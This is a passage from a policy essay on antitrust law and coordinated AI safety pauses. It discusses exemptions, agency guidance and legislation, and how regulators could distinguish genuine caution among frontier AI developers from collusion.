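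Announcing the delay could still help rivals settle on a common pace, which is the part of tacit collusion that firms find hardest without talking. Customers gain little from knowing that a training run will start six weeks late, so the usual defence of public announcements, that they help buyers plan, is weak here. The public does have an interest in knowing what a developer is doing about a danger, but the developer could serve that interest by describing the danger and its planned work, without saying that it hopes others will wait too.

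### Exemption, guidance or legislation

Amodei's waiver would cover conversations, whereas the exemption that Law360 describes would cover the slowdown itself. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, well before the September essay.

Felstead describes two laws that Congress could extend or copy. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will examine joint research under the rule of reason, and can limit damages to the plaintiff's actual losses. It excludes agreements that restrict output, so Congress would have to add an exception for safety pauses. Felstead would tie the exception to specific dangers and require each pause to be transparent, temporary and open to review. The Cybersecurity Information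 Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaching antitrust law, and Congress could create a similar rule for sharing information about dangers from frontier AI.

The second model is less likely to provide cover for collusion, because a developer can report a danger without revealing its plans to rivals. But a waiver that allows conversations still carries risk, even if it permits no joint slowdown. The students at Exeter charged far more once they could exchange messages. Any waiver would therefore need to limit what executives may discuss, and preferably require an official in the room.

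Guidance from the competition authorities would be quicker than a statute. The Justice Department and the FTC used to publish guidelines on collaboration between competitors, but withdrew them in December 2024. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal, so he might not oppose new guidelines even though he is suspicious of an exemption. The agencies have since opened a joint inquiry on the subject, and several submissions asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety. Developers can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a specific plan, through a procedure called a business review.

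Guidance offers limited protection because it does not bind courts or private plaintiffs. A favourable letter from the Justice Department would not have prevented the September lawsuit. Guidance is more useful for joint testing and incident reports, where the legal risk is already small, than for a formal pause.

Other lawyers and campaigners think the companies don't need an antitrust waiver. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that several existing routes allow more joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. Altman's reply also weakens the case for a waiver, since he thought OpenAI could begin without one.

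The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts of varied political views whether to leave the law alone or provide an exemption or guidance. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on November 17, reports that most opposed a formal exemption, though many of those would welcome guidance. One recommended business reviews but added that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the *Professional Engineers* case in objecting to letting officials weigh safety against competition at all, and warned that other social goals would soon follow. At least one would accept an exemption, arguing that explicit coordination without one could gradually weaken the rules.

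The Chamber chose the panel itself, so the answers may not represent the profession, but the members' agreement is notable because they started from different positions. Their answers apply better to information-sharing than to pacing. Several relied on the rule of reason to protect genuine cooperation, but courts might never apply that rule to a formal pause.

One member of the panel preferred regulation in advance, because the major developers had shown that their own incentives did not protect the public. Felstead also considers a statute the cleanest solution, though the least likely in the near term. If Congress required developers to stop at certain thresholds, they would be complying with the law rather than with an agreement among themselves. Even the plaintiffs in the September suit could accept this, since their lead lawyer objected to "private self-serving agreements". Senators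 Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill that month (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

Developers would still share an interest in going slowly and cheaply under a legal speed limit. They could lobby together for an unnecessarily low one, and Stigler thought favourable laws were among the easiest things for an industry to agree on. But a legal limit would make some collusion easier to notice. Developers that compete hard will usually work close to the limit, as lorry drivers with tight schedules do. If every licensed developer stayed far below it for a year, the regulator would have a reason to ask why.

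Ferguson's objection is strongest where a government caps the number of licences. Without a cap, a newcomer could undermine a group of developers that used its antitrust exemption to slow down for profit. A cap keeps newcomers out, so the exempt group would face neither new competitors nor prosecution. A government that wants both to cap licences and to slow development should therefore set the pace itself and leave antitrust law in force for everything else.

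### Telling caution from collusion

Since cautious and colluding developers behave alike at first, a regulator would have to look at how the restraint works, including who decides on it. Developers that jointly choose the length of their own pause have a reason to make it longer than safety requires, because each month saves them money or protects their prices. An official or evaluator who applies a published threshold has no such reason, unless a developer pays or employs them.

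A joint slowdown requires verification whether it serves safety or collusion, so the existence of verification doesn't show which one it serves. Who receives the results is better evidence. An evaluator can tell a regulator that a developer has exceeded a limit on the pace of development, and the regulator can then fine that developer. If the evaluator told the other developers instead, they could punish the offender by speeding up themselves. The threat of such retaliation sustains tacit collusion, and carrying it out would end the slowdown.

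A joint slowdown should cover only the dangerous work. A pause on AI that conducts AI research gives developers no reason to stop cutting subscription prices or improving a translation tool. Safety also cannot justify limiting safety work. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The companies used legitimate technical meetings to hold back a technology that would have protected the public.

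Finally, a regulator can check where developers redirect the resources they withdraw from new capabilities. If the pacing is genuine, much of that money and effort should go into testing, security and alignment. If developers keep the savings as profit, customers have paid for the delay without anyone becoming safer. The table compares how three kinds of developer behave after circumstances change.

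| Event | Cautious whatever rivals do | Cautious only if rivals are | Colluding to save money |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival speeds up | Keeps waiting | Probably speeds up | Speeds up |
| The safety problem is solved | Resumes | Resumes | Keeps waiting |
| A worse danger appears | Waits longer | Waits longer if rivals do | Changes little |
| Money is left over | Spends more on safety | Spends more on safety | Keeps it |

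Investigators can therefore tell whether a developer's restraint depended on its rivals' by watching what it does after one of them launches, and whether safety was the reason by watching what it does after a flaw is fixed. Neither observation shows whether the developers had an agreement, so investigators would also need messages, meeting notes or witnesses. An agreement could be illegal even if the developers sincerely wanted to prevent a catastrophe, and developers could collude tacitly for profit without breaking the law.

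Measuring the slowdown itself would be harder. METR finds that the length of the software tasks that AI can complete alone doubles about every four months, or grows eightfold in a year. If the doubling time rose to six months, the yearly increase would be fourfold, but a shortage of chips or a run of failed experiments could cause this as well as shared restraint could. The regulator could compare licensed developers with foreign ones that took no part in the pacing, much as Luco compared Chilean regions with and without the price website. If only the licensed developers slowed down, and their computing supply was unchanged, shared restraint would be the likely explanation.

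That comparison would take time, because each developer releases only a few major models a year and foreign developers may slow down too if they have less to copy. A regulator could tell within a few months whether a pause had freed resources for safety if it had records of each developer's monthly use of computing power, divided between capability research, safety work and serving customers. It would need the same records from before the pause, so a licensing law would have to require them from the start.
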